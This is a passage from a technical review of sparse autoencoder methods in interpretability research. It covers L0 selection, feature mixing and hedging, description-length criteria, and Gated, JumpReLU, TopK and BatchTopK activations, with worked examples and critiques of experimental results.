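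At an L0 of 2, the autoencoder learned all five features. BatchTopK also allows a fractional L0, because its limit is an average. At 1.8, the autoencoder no longer learned all five, even though training started from the correct solution. The latents for the four features other than $f_0$ each gained a positive component of $f_0$ but no component of one another. When the correlation was −0.4 instead, the component of $f_0$ was negative. Mixing increased as L0 fell further, and below 1.7 the latents hardly resembled the features.

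Negative mixing would be a nuisance in language, where most topics tend to exclude one another. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso imagine a latent for French poetry that also contains a negative component of a Harry Potter feature. The negative of a feature direction may not represent anything in the language model.

The larger experiment has 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations. The chance that a feature is present declines from 0.345 for the first to 0.05 for the last, and the reported true L0 is 11. (Those probabilities add up to only 9.9, so the features probably fired somewhat more often than listed.) Autoencoders with 50 latents gave these results:

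| L0 in training | Features learned |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every latent mixes features, worst for the common ones |
| 11 | All 50 correct |
| 18 | Many correct, others mixed |

The autoencoder trained at an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73. The correct dictionary, restricted to the same L0, had an error of 4.88, which is about the expected error from leaving out six features with strengths near 1. So the corrupted directions reduced the error by 44%.

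This undermines the usual way of comparing designs, which is to plot fidelity against L0 and prefer the higher curve. In this experiment, the correct dictionary has the worse curve at every L0 below 11. At an L0 of 1, according to the companion post *the sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, the trained latents bear almost no relation to the true features, yet they reconstruct much better than the correct dictionary. So a better curve can reflect more mixing when L0 is too low, and nobody knows in advance which L0 values are too low for a language model.

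Too high an L0 damages the features in a different way. Suppose an autoencoder may use two latents on an input with only one feature. It could learn the directions $f_1 - 0.2 f_2$ and $f_2 - 0.2 f_1$ (rescaled to length 1). Any input made of $f_1$ and $f_2$ is a positive combination of these, so the reconstruction is perfect, and the loss would be no lower with the true features. Many other pairs would reconstruct these inputs equally well.

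An earlier post, *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, compares L0 values that are too low and too high. Its experiment has 20 features, 19 of them positively correlated with $f_0$, and a true L0 of about 5. At an L0 of 4, all the other latents took on some of $f_0$. At 6, a few latents were slightly wrong, with no common pattern. At 8, most were badly wrong, but $f_0$ still did not spread systematically across them. Training therefore favors wrong features when L0 is too low and stops favoring the right ones when it is too high.

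### Does mixing require correlation?

The paper is inconsistent about whether features must be correlated to mix. According to Remark F.3, which follows the theorem, they only need to occur together. But Appendix D.1 reports no mixing in the five-feature experiment when the correlation is zero. Two independent features that are each present on 40% of inputs still occur together on 16% of them, so by the remark they should have mixed.

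According to the remark, the negative components appear because a negative tilt lowers the loss when features are anti-correlated. That doesn't follow from the theorem. Strengths are positive, so $m_i m_j$ is positive however the features are correlated, and the tilt should always be towards the missing feature.

Biases probably account for both discrepancies, since the theorem leaves them out and the trained autoencoders have them. Consider the inputs on which latent $j$ is off. If the decoder bias has a component $c_j$ along $f_j$, the reconstruction along that direction is roughly

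$$c_j + \varepsilon z_i$$

where $z_i$ is the value of latent $i$. This is a straight-line prediction of $m_j$ from $z_i$, with the bias as intercept and the tilt as slope. Without an intercept, the best slope is positive whenever the two features ever occur together. With one, the slope has the sign of their covariance on these inputs, so it is negative for features that avoid each other. For independent features it is zero, at least under BatchTopK, where a latent's chance of making the cut depends almost entirely on its own strength.

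An earlier experiment supports this explanation. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an autoencoder with a single latent on two independent features. The latent learned $f_1$ cleanly, while the decoder bias learned $f_2$ with a magnitude of 0.2. This is equal to the probability that $f_2$ was present, as a regression with zero slope would predict.

So correlation between features does seem to be what matters in autoencoders with biases. Chanin and colleagues expect nearly every feature in a language model to be correlated with some others, so the problem would still arise there.

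### Too few latents in the dictionary

*Feature Hedging* is mainly about the related problem of autoencoders too narrow to give every feature a latent. In the single-latent experiments, $f_2$ has no latent of its own, so only the bias and the latent for $f_1$ can help reconstruct it. When $f_2$ occurred only with $f_1$, as a specific concept occurs only with a general one, the latent absorbed a component of $f_2$ about a quarter as large as its component of $f_1$. When the two features were anti-correlated, its $f_2$ component was negative. Chanin and colleagues call this feature hedging. An autoencoder with two latents learned both features correctly in the correlated and anti-correlated cases.

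A stronger L1 penalty removed the hedging in only one case, where the features were positively correlated but $f_2$ could also appear alone. In that case, mixing $f_2$ into the encoder makes the latent fire more often, which the penalty discourages. In the other two cases, mixing doesn't make the latent fire more often, so the penalty doesn't discourage it.

Widening a sparse autoencoder reduces hedging, which comes from the reconstruction loss, but worsens feature absorption, which comes from the pressure for sparsity. Hedging alters both the encoder and decoder directions of a latent, whereas absorption leaves the general latent's decoder direction intact and changes its encoder so that the latent stays off when the specific feature is present.

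To measure hedging in a language model, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continued training. They also continued training the original for the same length of time without the new latents. If an old latent's decoder direction included a component of a feature that now has its own latent, the direction should lose that component. The hedging degree is the average movement of the old decoder directions within the space spanned by the new ones, minus the corresponding figure for random directions.

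In one case on Gemma-2-2B, a new latent responded to links to CSS files (style sheets) in HTML. The old latent that lost the largest component of the new one responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links. Hedging fell steeply as the autoencoder's width increased from 128 to 65,536, but never reached zero.

L0 had only a minor effect on this measure, even between about 5 and 200. This is weak evidence that a low L0 is harmless, because the test is poor at detecting the harm. It shows which components separate from existing latents when new latents are added. When L0 is too low, features mix even though they already have latents, and adding more latents doesn't let more of them fire at once.

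The two causes can also act together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders with only 25 latents on their 50-feature data. The latents were cleanest when L0 was near 7.6 instead of 11. On average, 7.6 of the 25 most common features were present at once. Even at this L0, the latents contained components of the rarer features. The correct L0 therefore depends on the autoencoder's width, and setting it correctly doesn't eliminate hedging.

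*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that, in experiments with artificial data, some latents in narrow autoencoders fire for a feature on its own but not when several features are present together. This may be a consequence of hedging.

A larger artificial test in *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives an idea of how much error remains. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, some correlated and some arranged in hierarchies, with a true L0 of 34. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders with only 4,096 latents, because real autoencoders almost certainly have too few latents as well. They scored how well each latent detects its best-matching feature using F1, which combines precision (how often the latent is right when it fires) with recall (how often it fires when the feature is present).

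At L0 values from 15 to 45, the best autoencoder design reached an F1 of about 0.88, while classifiers trained directly on the labelled features averaged 0.97. Strengthening the correlations between features raised explained variance and slightly lowered F1, as would be expected if the autoencoder were mixing correlated features together.

### Looking for the correct L0 in language models

For a language model, researchers have to infer the true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a measure that needs only the decoder. For $n$ latents with decoder directions $d_i$, the decoder pairwise cosine similarity is

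$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(d_i, d_j)\right|$$

If many latents contain the same stray feature, their directions become more alike. Two otherwise perpendicular latents that contain amounts $\gamma_i$ and $\gamma_j$ of a shared feature have a cosine similarity of $\gamma_i \gamma_j$, or 0.09 if both amounts are 0.3. For comparison, the cosine similarity of random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B averages about 0.017 in absolute value.

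In the 50-feature experiment, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0, and this remained roughly true when the 50 features had to share 40 dimensions. However, a low value does not prove that the features are correct. Thoroughly mixed directions can still be perpendicular, as in the earlier example of the 45-degree rotation, and their $c_{\text{dec}}$ would then also be zero.

The language-model tests used BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents, trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B at a range of L0 values, and compared $c_{\text{dec}}$ with sparse probing performance on more than 100 tasks. On layer 7 of the Llama model, $c_{\text{dec}}$ had a clear minimum. On layer 5 of Gemma, it was high at low L0, dropped sharply, and then stayed nearly flat over a long range. In both models, the curve had an elbow near an L0 of 200, just above the point where $c_{\text{dec}}$ starts to climb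 as L0 falls, and sparse probing performance also peaked there. Layer 12 of Gemma gave a similar result.

The agreement between probing and $c_{\text{dec}}$ is somewhat informative because probing uses labelled concepts and $c_{\text{dec}}$ does not. Chanin found this version of probing, with 113 datasets, to be the most reliable of the SAEBench measures in the audit, but it did not distinguish well between similar autoencoders. When Chanin compared four variants of one design using probes with 16 latents, a different variant scored best for each of three training seeds. The poor results at very low L0 are therefore more certain than the exact position of the peak.

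The peak could also occur without mixing. An autoencoder with few active latents may miss a concept that is weakly present, while one with many may have latents that activate for absent concepts. In the *SynthSAEBench* experiments, raising L0 increased recall and reduced precision. This trade-off can produce a peak in F1 even if the directions don't change. The rise in $c_{\text{dec}}$ at low L0 is better evidence than the peak that the directions do change.

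If the correct L0 is near 200, many autoencoders in use are too sparse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that most of those listed on Neuronpedia, a public library, had an L0 below 100. They estimate that the correct L0 for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B is about 200 to 250. But that estimate comes from autoencoders of one width, and the narrow-autoencoder experiment implies that smaller dictionaries need a lower L0. Because the library covers many models, layers and widths, the comparison suggests a general problem but doesn't show how far off any particular autoencoder is.

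Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend $c_{\text{dec}}$ mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low, because its minimum can be broad. They tested only a few layers of two small models, and they assume that features are linear directions. Finding the elbow also takes a series of training runs, since their automatic search works well on artificial data but needs a lot of tuning on language models.

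The correct L0 may differ between latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how strongly decoder directions project onto training inputs, because latents that mix features should project at least slightly onto almost every input. At L0 values of 10 and 2,000, the projections spread widely around zero, and at 200 they were much more concentrated. At 750, most were even more concentrated, but a second group had large projections. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 is too high for some latents and too low for others. A separate threshold for each latent might help.

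### Choosing the level by description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, take a different approach to choosing the level. They treat the autoencoder as a code for sending activation vectors to someone else. The message contains the latent values for every input and the decoder that turns them back into vectors, and they prefer the shortest message that keeps the error within a set tolerance. This is the minimum description length principle, so they call the result an MDL-SAE. The sender transmits the decoder only once, so with a large dataset the latent values make up nearly all of the length. With $n$ latents and $B$ bits for each active value, the number of bits for one input's latent values is at most about

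$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 n)$$

Lowering L0 shortens the message, but keeping the error the same then requires a wider dictionary, which increases the number of bits needed to identify each active latent. For a GPT-2 autoencoder with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per value, the formula gives 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 entries of the activation vector at the same precision takes 5,376 bits.

At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, with an L0 of 1. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate its code length as 13,993 bits, but they multiply the two terms in the bracket instead of adding them. Adding them gives about 2,006 bits, which is still longer than the ordinary autoencoder's code. The comparison is also rough, because the ordinary autoencoder loses 7% of the variance and the other two codes lose none.

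To apply the rule, they train autoencoders with different widths and L0 values that all reach the same error. They round the latent values as coarsely as the error tolerance allows, compute the length of each code from how often each value occurs, and pick the shortest. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the shortest code used latents that looked like pen strokes. Sparser, wider autoencoders had latents that looked like whole digits, and denser, narrower ones had latents that looked like small fragments. The strokes are arguably the most useful parts because they recur in many digits, but this result comes from one small image dataset.

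Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that the rule can't be used to find the right L0 for a given width. Changing L0 at a fixed width changes the error, so the autoencoders no longer meet the condition for comparison. Description length is used to choose width and L0 together for a given error, whereas $c_{\text{dec}}$ is used to find the best L0 for a given width.

Description length can nevertheless resist the pair latent from the two-feature example. Ayonrinde and colleagues analyse the same kind of choice, between coding two features separately and giving their combination its own latent. The combination always lowers L0, but it doesn't always shorten the code. If each latent is coded independently, a latent that is on with probability $p$ takes

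$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits on average. In the example, $f_1$ is present on 80% of inputs and $f_2$ on 40%, so separate latents take $H(0.8) + H(0.4)$, or 1.69 bits, with an L0 of 1.2. A latent for $f_1$ alone and one for the pair are each on for 40% of inputs. They take 1.94 bits, although their L0 is only 0.8. Both codes are exact if two latents may fire, and the shorter one has the correct features.

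That result depends on how often the features appear apart. If $f_1$ appeared alone on only 5% of inputs and the pair still appeared together on 40%, the separate code would take 1.96 bits and the code with the pair latent would take 1.26. The rule would then select the pair latent, even though the underlying features are the same.

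## Do gated and thresholded activations loosen the trade-off?

An autoencoder trained with an L1 penalty reconstructs less accurately than its number of active latents would allow, because the penalty also lowers the values of those latents. In 2024, several teams replaced the ReLU activation to remove this extra error. Their designs reconstruct more accurately at the same L0 but can't recover features that have no active latent.

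### How an L1 penalty shrinks the latents

Suppose a feature is present with strength $a$, one latent has exactly its direction, and no other latent overlaps with it. If the latent takes the value $f$, the loss is

$$(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to $f$ is $-2(a-f) + \lambda$, which is zero at $f = a - \lambda/2$. With $a = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, the latent is 0.8. The squared error is then 0.04 and the penalty 0.32, for a total of 0.36. The true value of 1 would give no error but a penalty of 0.40, so minimizing the loss makes the latent too small.

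Lowering the latent's value doesn't reduce L0, because the latent stays active. The penalty makes the code sparser only by switching off latents for features weaker than $\lambda/2$, here 0.2, but it also subtracts $\lambda/2$ from every latent that stays on.

The earlier vector with coefficients 4, 3, 2 and 1 shows how much error this shrinkage can add. To leave only the two strongest latents active, the penalty must subtract at least 2 from each value. Subtracting 2 leaves those latents with values of 2 and 1, and the squared error is 13. With their correct values, the error would be 5. A better activation function can remove the additional error of 8, but the remaining 5 comes from the two omitted features.

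In *Fixing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, Wright and Sharkey (2024) derived this formula and looked for the effect in Pythia-70M. In five of the six layers, the reconstructions averaged 84% to 89% of the length of the original activation vectors. That alone is weak evidence of shrinkage, because a reconstruction is also shorter when it omits part of the original. For example, an unbiased autoencoder that captures 80% of the squared length would produce vectors about 89% as long as the originals.

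Their second experiment is more convincing. They froze the encoder, gave each latent a scaling factor, and trained these factors and the decoder without a penalty. The same latents still fired, but the squared error fell by about 9% on average, and the gap in perplexity between the original language model and the one running on reconstructions shrank by 24%. Training only the scaling factors reduced the error by 6% and the gap by 16%. So the latents' values had been too low, but correcting them removed only a small part of the error.

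The one-feature formula only partly describes the corrections. It implies that shrinkage doesn't depend on how often a feature occurs, but the scaling factors were larger for latents that fired more often (the correlation with log frequency was 0.79). Wright and Sharkey suspect that interference also distorts the values of rare latents in a way that rescaling can't correct.

### Separating detection from strength

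An encoder has two jobs, which are to detect the features that are present and to estimate their strengths. Only detection needs a sparsity penalty. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore split the encoder into two paths:

$$\pi = W_{\text{gate}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{gate}}$$

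$$m = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{mag}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{mag}}\big)$$

Latent $i$ takes the value $m_i$ if $\pi_i$ is positive, and zero otherwise. The two paths share weights because separate encoder matrices would increase the parameter count by half. Each row of $W_{\text{mag}}$ is the matching row of $W_{\text{gate}}$ multiplied by a learned positive factor $e^{r_i}$, so the paths use the same direction for each latent but can differ in scale and bias.

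The loss has three terms:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\|\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi)\|_1 \;+\; \|x - \hat{x}_{\text{frozen}}(\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi))\|_2^2$$

The first term is the ordinary reconstruction loss, which trains the decoder and the magnitude path. It provides no gradient through the gate's on-off step, because a small change in $\pi_i$ usually doesn't switch the latent on or off. The second term applies the L1 penalty to the positive gate values and, on its own, would close every gate. The third term counteracts this by using the positive gate values as latents and measuring how well they reconstruct $x$. Training holds the decoder fixed in this term, so the shrunken gate values don't influence the decoder directions.

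A commenter on the LessWrong post *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* pointed out that, apart from the frozen decoder, the second and third terms form the loss of a standard ReLU autoencoder. The gate values therefore still shrink, but this no longer affects the output value. In the one-feature example with $\lambda = 0.4$, the gate value settles at 0.8. Because this is positive, the latent is on, and the magnitude path can give it the full value of 1. A feature of strength 0.15 still does not activate its latent, because its best gate value is zero.

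Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested Gated autoencoders on GELU-1L (a one-layer research model), five layers of Pythia-2.8B and four layers of Gemma-7B. In the two larger models, they trained separate autoencoders on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs. Because a Gated autoencoder takes up to 50% more compute per training step, they gave the standard autoencoders 50% more latents.

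Their results for layer 20 of Gemma-7B include several pairs with nearly equal L0. The table shows how much the language model's prediction loss increases when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. The model's normal loss is 2.54.

| Activations | Standard: L0 | Standard: loss increase | Gated: L0 | Gated: loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 16.0 | 0.94 | 15.6 | 0.39 |
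| Residual stream | 27.8 | 0.49 | 28.5 | 0.24 |
| MLP output | 24.5 | 0.025 | 24.4 | 0.018 |
| Attention output | 18.7 | 0.0065 | 18.7 | 0.0040 |

The Gated autoencoders reduce the damage by 30% to 58%. On the residual stream, the Gated autoencoder with an L0 of 15.6 does less damage than the standard one with an L0 of 27.8. This fits the paper's summary that, at many sites, Gated autoencoders need half as many active latents as standard ones to recover the same loss. Three Gated runs with the same penalty and an L0 near 28 gave loss increases between 0.23 and 0.25, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain the residual-stream results.

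The gap is harder to interpret at other layers. At layer 6 of Gemma-7B, only 5% to 39% of the latents in the standard residual-stream autoencoders were alive, while nearly all were alive in most of the Gated ones. Some of the Gated autoencoders' advantage at that layer probably comes from poor training of the standard ones. Layer 20 gives a fairer comparison, because at least 88% of the latents were alive in every autoencoder in the two residual-stream pairs.

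Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured shrinkage by dividing the scale of the reconstructions by the scale that would minimise the squared error. Unlike the ratio of reconstruction length to input length, this measure is 1 for an unbiased autoencoder even if its reconstructions are incomplete. In the two residual-stream pairs, it was 0.81 and 0.88 for the standard autoencoders and 1.00 for both Gated ones.

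### Better values explain only part of the gain

Most of the Gated design's gain over a standard autoencoder must come from better encoder or decoder directions rather than from correcting shrinkage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze a trained standard autoencoder on GELU-1L and learned only a rescaling and a shift for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to the Gated design.

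To compare the decoders alone, they discarded the encoders and selected latents with gradient pursuit, the step-by-step algorithm that Engels and colleagues also used. The Gated dictionaries kept a small advantage at most sparsity levels, but the best standard dictionary, trained at an L0 of about 99, was comparable to the best Gated one, trained at an L0 of about 20. When gradient pursuit could use only 10 latents, standard dictionaries trained at an L0 near 100 outperformed those trained near 10. This suggests that a strong L1 penalty harms the dictionary. The comparison is imperfect, though, because standard autoencoders often have many barely active latents, which inflate L0.

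Performance fell when the auxiliary term could also update the decoder. Completely separating the two encoder matrices gave slightly worse results, despite the extra parameters.

Since feature mixing can also improve reconstruction at a matched L0, these results leave open whether the Gated latents are more meaningful.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues asked raters, all authors or colleagues, to judge whether individual latents were interpretable. Five raters judged 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B, and seven judged 192 from Gemma-7B, without knowing which design each latent came from. With "no" scored as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2, the Gated latents averaged 0.13 points higher, with an interval from 0 to 0.26. (This is labelled a 90% interval in the paper's text but a 95% interval in a figure caption.) A one-sided test for a Gated advantage gave $p = 0.06$.

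The difference came almost entirely from MLP outputs, where it was 0.40, compared with 0.05 for attention outputs and −0.07 for the residual stream. Because the study compared three sites and used a subjective rating, the MLP result needs replication. The study makes a large loss of interpretability unlikely, but it doesn't establish a gain.

### A threshold for each latent

With tied weights, a Gated encoder is equivalent to a single encoder with a threshold for each latent. Write $\pi_i$ now for the encoder's output for latent $i$ before the activation function. The latent takes the value

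$$z_i = \begin{cases} \pi_i & \text{if } \pi_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This function is called JumpReLU because its output jumps from zero to $\theta_i$ as $\pi_i$ crosses the threshold. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trained the thresholds directly, without a second path or an auxiliary loss.

A threshold can exclude false activations without shrinking true ones, which ReLU can't do even when there is no L1 penalty. Because features overlap, the encoder's output for an absent feature is often slightly positive. Suppose it can reach 0.5 when the feature is absent and is 2 when the feature is present. ReLU can exclude the false activations only if the bias falls by 0.5, which also lowers the true activation to 1.5. A JumpReLU threshold of 0.5 excludes them and leaves the 2 unchanged.

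The training loss penalises the number of active latents instead of their size:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i \mathbf{1}[\pi_i > \theta_i]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when latent $i$ is active and 0 otherwise. For a single feature of strength $a$, leaving the latent off adds an error of $a^2$ to the loss, and switching it on with the correct value adds a penalty of $\lambda$. The loss is therefore lowest when the latent switches on only if $a$ exceeds $\sqrt{\lambda}$ and then outputs $a$ in full. On the vector with coefficients 4, 3, 2 and 1, any $\lambda$ between 4 and 9 keeps the 4 and the 3 at their full values. The error is then 5, the minimum for two active latents.

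Ordinary gradient descent can't learn the thresholds from this loss. On a single input, moving $\theta_i$ slightly almost never changes whether the latent is on, so the gradient is zero. But a slight increase in the threshold does switch the latent off on a few inputs out of a large number, so the average loss changes smoothly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive its gradient:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\,2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}) \,\big|\, \pi_i = \theta_i\big] - \lambda\Big)\, p_i(\theta_i)$$

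Here $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction, and $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the probability density of encoder outputs at the threshold. The expectation is the error added by switching the latent off at the threshold, and $\lambda$ is the penalty saved. For an isolated feature, the added error is $\theta_i^2$. If $\lambda = 0.16$ and the threshold is 0.3, switching the latent off adds an error of 0.09 and saves a penalty of 0.16, so gradient descent raises the threshold until the two are equal at 0.4.

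Training estimates this gradient using only the inputs in a batch for which $\pi_i$ lies in a narrow window around $\theta_i$. It does this with a straight-through estimator, which replaces the true derivative with an artificial one when computing gradients. For the step function in the penalty, the artificial derivative is $-1/\varepsilon$ inside a window of width $\varepsilon$ and zero outside it. The estimate is noisy if the window is too narrow, because few inputs fall inside it, and biased if the window is too wide, because it includes inputs far from the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 0.001$, after scaling the activation vectors to a mean squared length of 1.

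The count penalty affects only the thresholds, so the encoder and decoder weights are trained only on the reconstruction loss, as in TopK. This removes the cause of shrinkage but not of feature mixing.

### JumpReLU compared with Gated and TopK

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU, Gated and TopK autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. They trained each on 8 billion tokens and again covered the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs. At a given L0, JumpReLU consistently degraded the language model's predictions less than Gated did, and it matched or often slightly beat TopK. They present the results as curves and describe JumpReLU overall as "a mild improvement". The published comparison covers only one language model, although they report similar preliminary results on Pythia.

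Part of the advantage over Gated may come from latents that fire very often. JumpReLU and TopK produced more latents active on over 10% of tokens than Gated did. These made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, or fewer than 80 latents. But even 70 latents that each fire on 10% of tokens would add an average of seven active latents per token, out of a total (L0) below 100. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest that Gated autoencoders may be close to the best fidelity possible without such latents. If so, JumpReLU improves reconstruction partly by capturing dense signals, as one would expect from Sun and colleagues' work.

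These frequent latents tended to be less interpretable, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues cite a TopK comparison in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that found the same pattern. The frequent latents are too few to change an average over randomly chosen latents much.

In the human study, five raters each judged one latent from each of 81 autoencoders, with L0 values near 20, 75 and 150. All three designs received a similar distribution of ratings. Each design had 135 ratings, which gives a share near one half a 95% margin of error of about eight percentage points, so the study could miss a modest difference between designs.

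The automated study was much larger, with 1,000 latents from each of 154 autoencoders. Gemini Flash, a Google language model, wrote the explanations and made the predictions. The mean correlation between the predictions and the true values was slightly higher for JumpReLU than for Gated, and slightly higher again for TopK. Variation within each design was much larger than these differences.

Random sampling error is negligible with so many latents, but the test had other weaknesses. Gemini Flash couldn't see the true values while predicting, but it made its predictions on the same passages it had used to write the explanations, so a good score doesn't show that an explanation works on new text. The averages also combine autoencoders with very different L0 values. Latents from an untrained JumpReLU autoencoder scored much lower but still clearly above zero, so part of every score comes from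 patterns that don't depend on learned features.

### TopK removes shrinkage too

A TopK autoencoder has no L1 penalty, so nothing in its loss pushes the selected values down. Gao and colleagues checked this by holding a trained autoencoder's decoder and active latents fixed and optimising only the latents' values. For ReLU autoencoders, the optimised values were higher than the originals on average, while for TopK they showed no such bias and differed less from the originals. Optimising the values improved both designs but closed only part of the gap between them. The Gated experiment showed the same pattern on different language models and with a different replacement for ReLU.

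At a width of 32,768 latents, TopK had a lower squared error than ReLU for the same L0 and was comparable to Gated. Its advantage over ReLU grew with width. When Gao and colleagues instead measured damage to GPT-2 small's predictions with 131,072 latents, TopK outperformed both ReLU and Gated. TopK also outperformed ProLU, an earlier thresholded activation that uses a different approximate gradient from JumpReLU.

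They also found some evidence that TopK latents are easier to describe. They used an automatic method that explains a latent as a set of short token patterns, such as a particular word followed by any other word. At a similar L0, these explanations covered at least 1.5 times as large a share of a latent's activations for TopK as for ReLU, and their precision was at most 10% lower. The method can express only very simple patterns, so it provides little evidence about latents for abstract concepts.

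In the 2024 studies, all three designs beat ReLU with an L1 penalty, but the order of the three varies. Gated roughly matches TopK in one comparison of squared error but does worse on prediction loss. The differences are small enough that the choice of language model, metric or training settings could change the ranking. Results on broader benchmarks of interpretability and usefulness don't simply follow this ranking either.

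### What recent autoencoders use

Large public releases now use thresholds or TopK. *Gemma Scope* (Google DeepMind, 2024) used JumpReLU in more than 400 autoencoders covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) also used JumpReLU, for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and added a penalty on firing frequency that prevented latents from firing on a large share of tokens.

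For Alibaba's Qwen models, practice is divided. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides TopK autoencoders for seven models, with $k$ set to 50 or 100. He and colleagues chose JumpReLU for their Qwen3 suite, citing its slight advantage over Gated and TopK in earlier work. They trained towards a target L0, a technique that *Jumping Ahead* had introduced by replacing the count penalty with

$$\lambda\left(\frac{\text{active latents}}{L_0^{\text{target}}} - 1\right)^2$$

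This gives JumpReLU direct control over L0, one of TopK's practical advantages. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, describes both activations.

Newer activation functions can improve the values of active latents a little further. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) replaces the fixed activation with a trainable ratio of polynomials. Under certain assumptions, it has a lower expected error than JumpReLU at the same average L0. In the argument for this result, the same latents stay active and only their values change, so features without an active latent are still missing from the reconstruction.

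The same limit applies to Gated, JumpReLU and TopK. In the example with coefficients 4, 3, 2 and 1, they can lower the error from 13 to 5 with two active latents, but going below 5 takes a third latent or a different dictionary. In practice, replacing L1-trained ReLU autoencoders with these designs brought a large improvement at a given L0, and improvements since then have been small. For a researcher who already uses JumpReLU or TopK, another change of activation is unlikely to make a very low L0 harmless.

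ReLU, Gated and JumpReLU autoencoders all activate more latents on some inputs than on others, because each latent switches on independently, so a variable number of active latents is not new to later methods either. Only TopK fixes the number, and BatchTopK relaxes that rule. JumpReLU's small lead over TopK on Gemma 2 9B suggests that varying the number improved fidelity at most modestly there, although the two designs also differ in how they choose which latents fire.

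## Does it help to share one sparsity budget across many inputs?

Gao and colleagues thought TopK's fixed number of latents per token was probably suboptimal, and wrote that training would ideally constrain only the average number. One way to do that is to let inputs share a budget.

Suppose input A contains one feature, with strength 3, input B contains three, with strengths 3, 2 and 2, and all the features are perpendicular. If each input gets $k = 2$ active latents, A uses only one and B loses a feature of strength 2, so the squared error is 4 out of a total squared length of 26. If the two inputs share four active latents, A uses one, B uses three, and the error is zero.

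The same argument holds for any number of inputs. With perpendicular features and correct directions, a shared budget minimizes error by keeping the largest coefficients across all inputs. TopK also requires exactly $k$ coefficients per input, which can't lower the error. Real autoencoders also have to learn the directions, so this guarantee doesn't apply to them.

### BatchTopK

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, apply this rule to training batches. For a batch of $n$ tokens, the encoder computes a value for every latent on every token. BatchTopK keeps the $nk$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then reconstructs each activation vector from its remaining active latents, and training minimises the squared error plus the AuxK loss for dead latents. With 4,096 tokens, 12,288 latents and $k = 32$, BatchTopK keeps 131,072 of about 50 million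 values.

This rule is awkward to use after training, because the latents that fire on a token depend on the rest of the batch. The same sentence could get different latents when processed alongside different text, and a token processed alone would get exactly $k$. Bussmann and colleagues therefore switch to a fixed threshold at inference, when the trained autoencoder is in use:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\min\{z_{ij}(X) : z_{ij}(X) > 0\}\big]$$

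Here $z_{ij}(X)$ is the value of latent $j$ on token $i$ of batch $X$ after the selection. The threshold $\theta$ is the smallest value kept in a batch, averaged over several batches. If the smallest kept values in three batches are 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, then $\theta$ is 2.0, and a latent fires on a new token only if its value is above 2.0. This is a JumpReLU activation with one threshold for all latents. L0 is then only approximately $k$, and it can drift on text that differs from the training data.

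### Results on two language models

Bussmann and colleagues trained autoencoders on the residual stream of GPT-2 small (layer 8) and Gemma 2 2B (layer 12), using a billion tokens for each. On GPT-2 small, they tried four widths from 3,072 to 24,576 latents at $k = 32$. BatchTopK largely had lower squared error than TopK and degraded the language model's predictions less. It also beat TopK at $k = 16$, 32 and 64, on GPT-2 small with 12,288 latents and on Gemma with 16,384.

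The comparison with JumpReLU was less one-sided. BatchTopK did better on both measures at every sparsity level on GPT-2 small. On Gemma it had lower squared error at every level, but it did less damage to predictions only at $k = 16$. These comparisons are also less exact than those with TopK, because Bussmann and colleagues could match JumpReLU's L0 only roughly, by adjusting its penalty. Their JumpReLU autoencoders also had no auxiliary loss to revive dead latents. The researchers did not test whether BatchTopK's latents were interpretable, but expected them to be about as interpretable as TopK's because the designs are similar.

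With BatchTopK, the number of active latents per token ranged from one to more than 80. A separate peak at the low end of the distribution came from the start-of-text token, a marker placed before each passage, where the language model has not yet processed any of the text.

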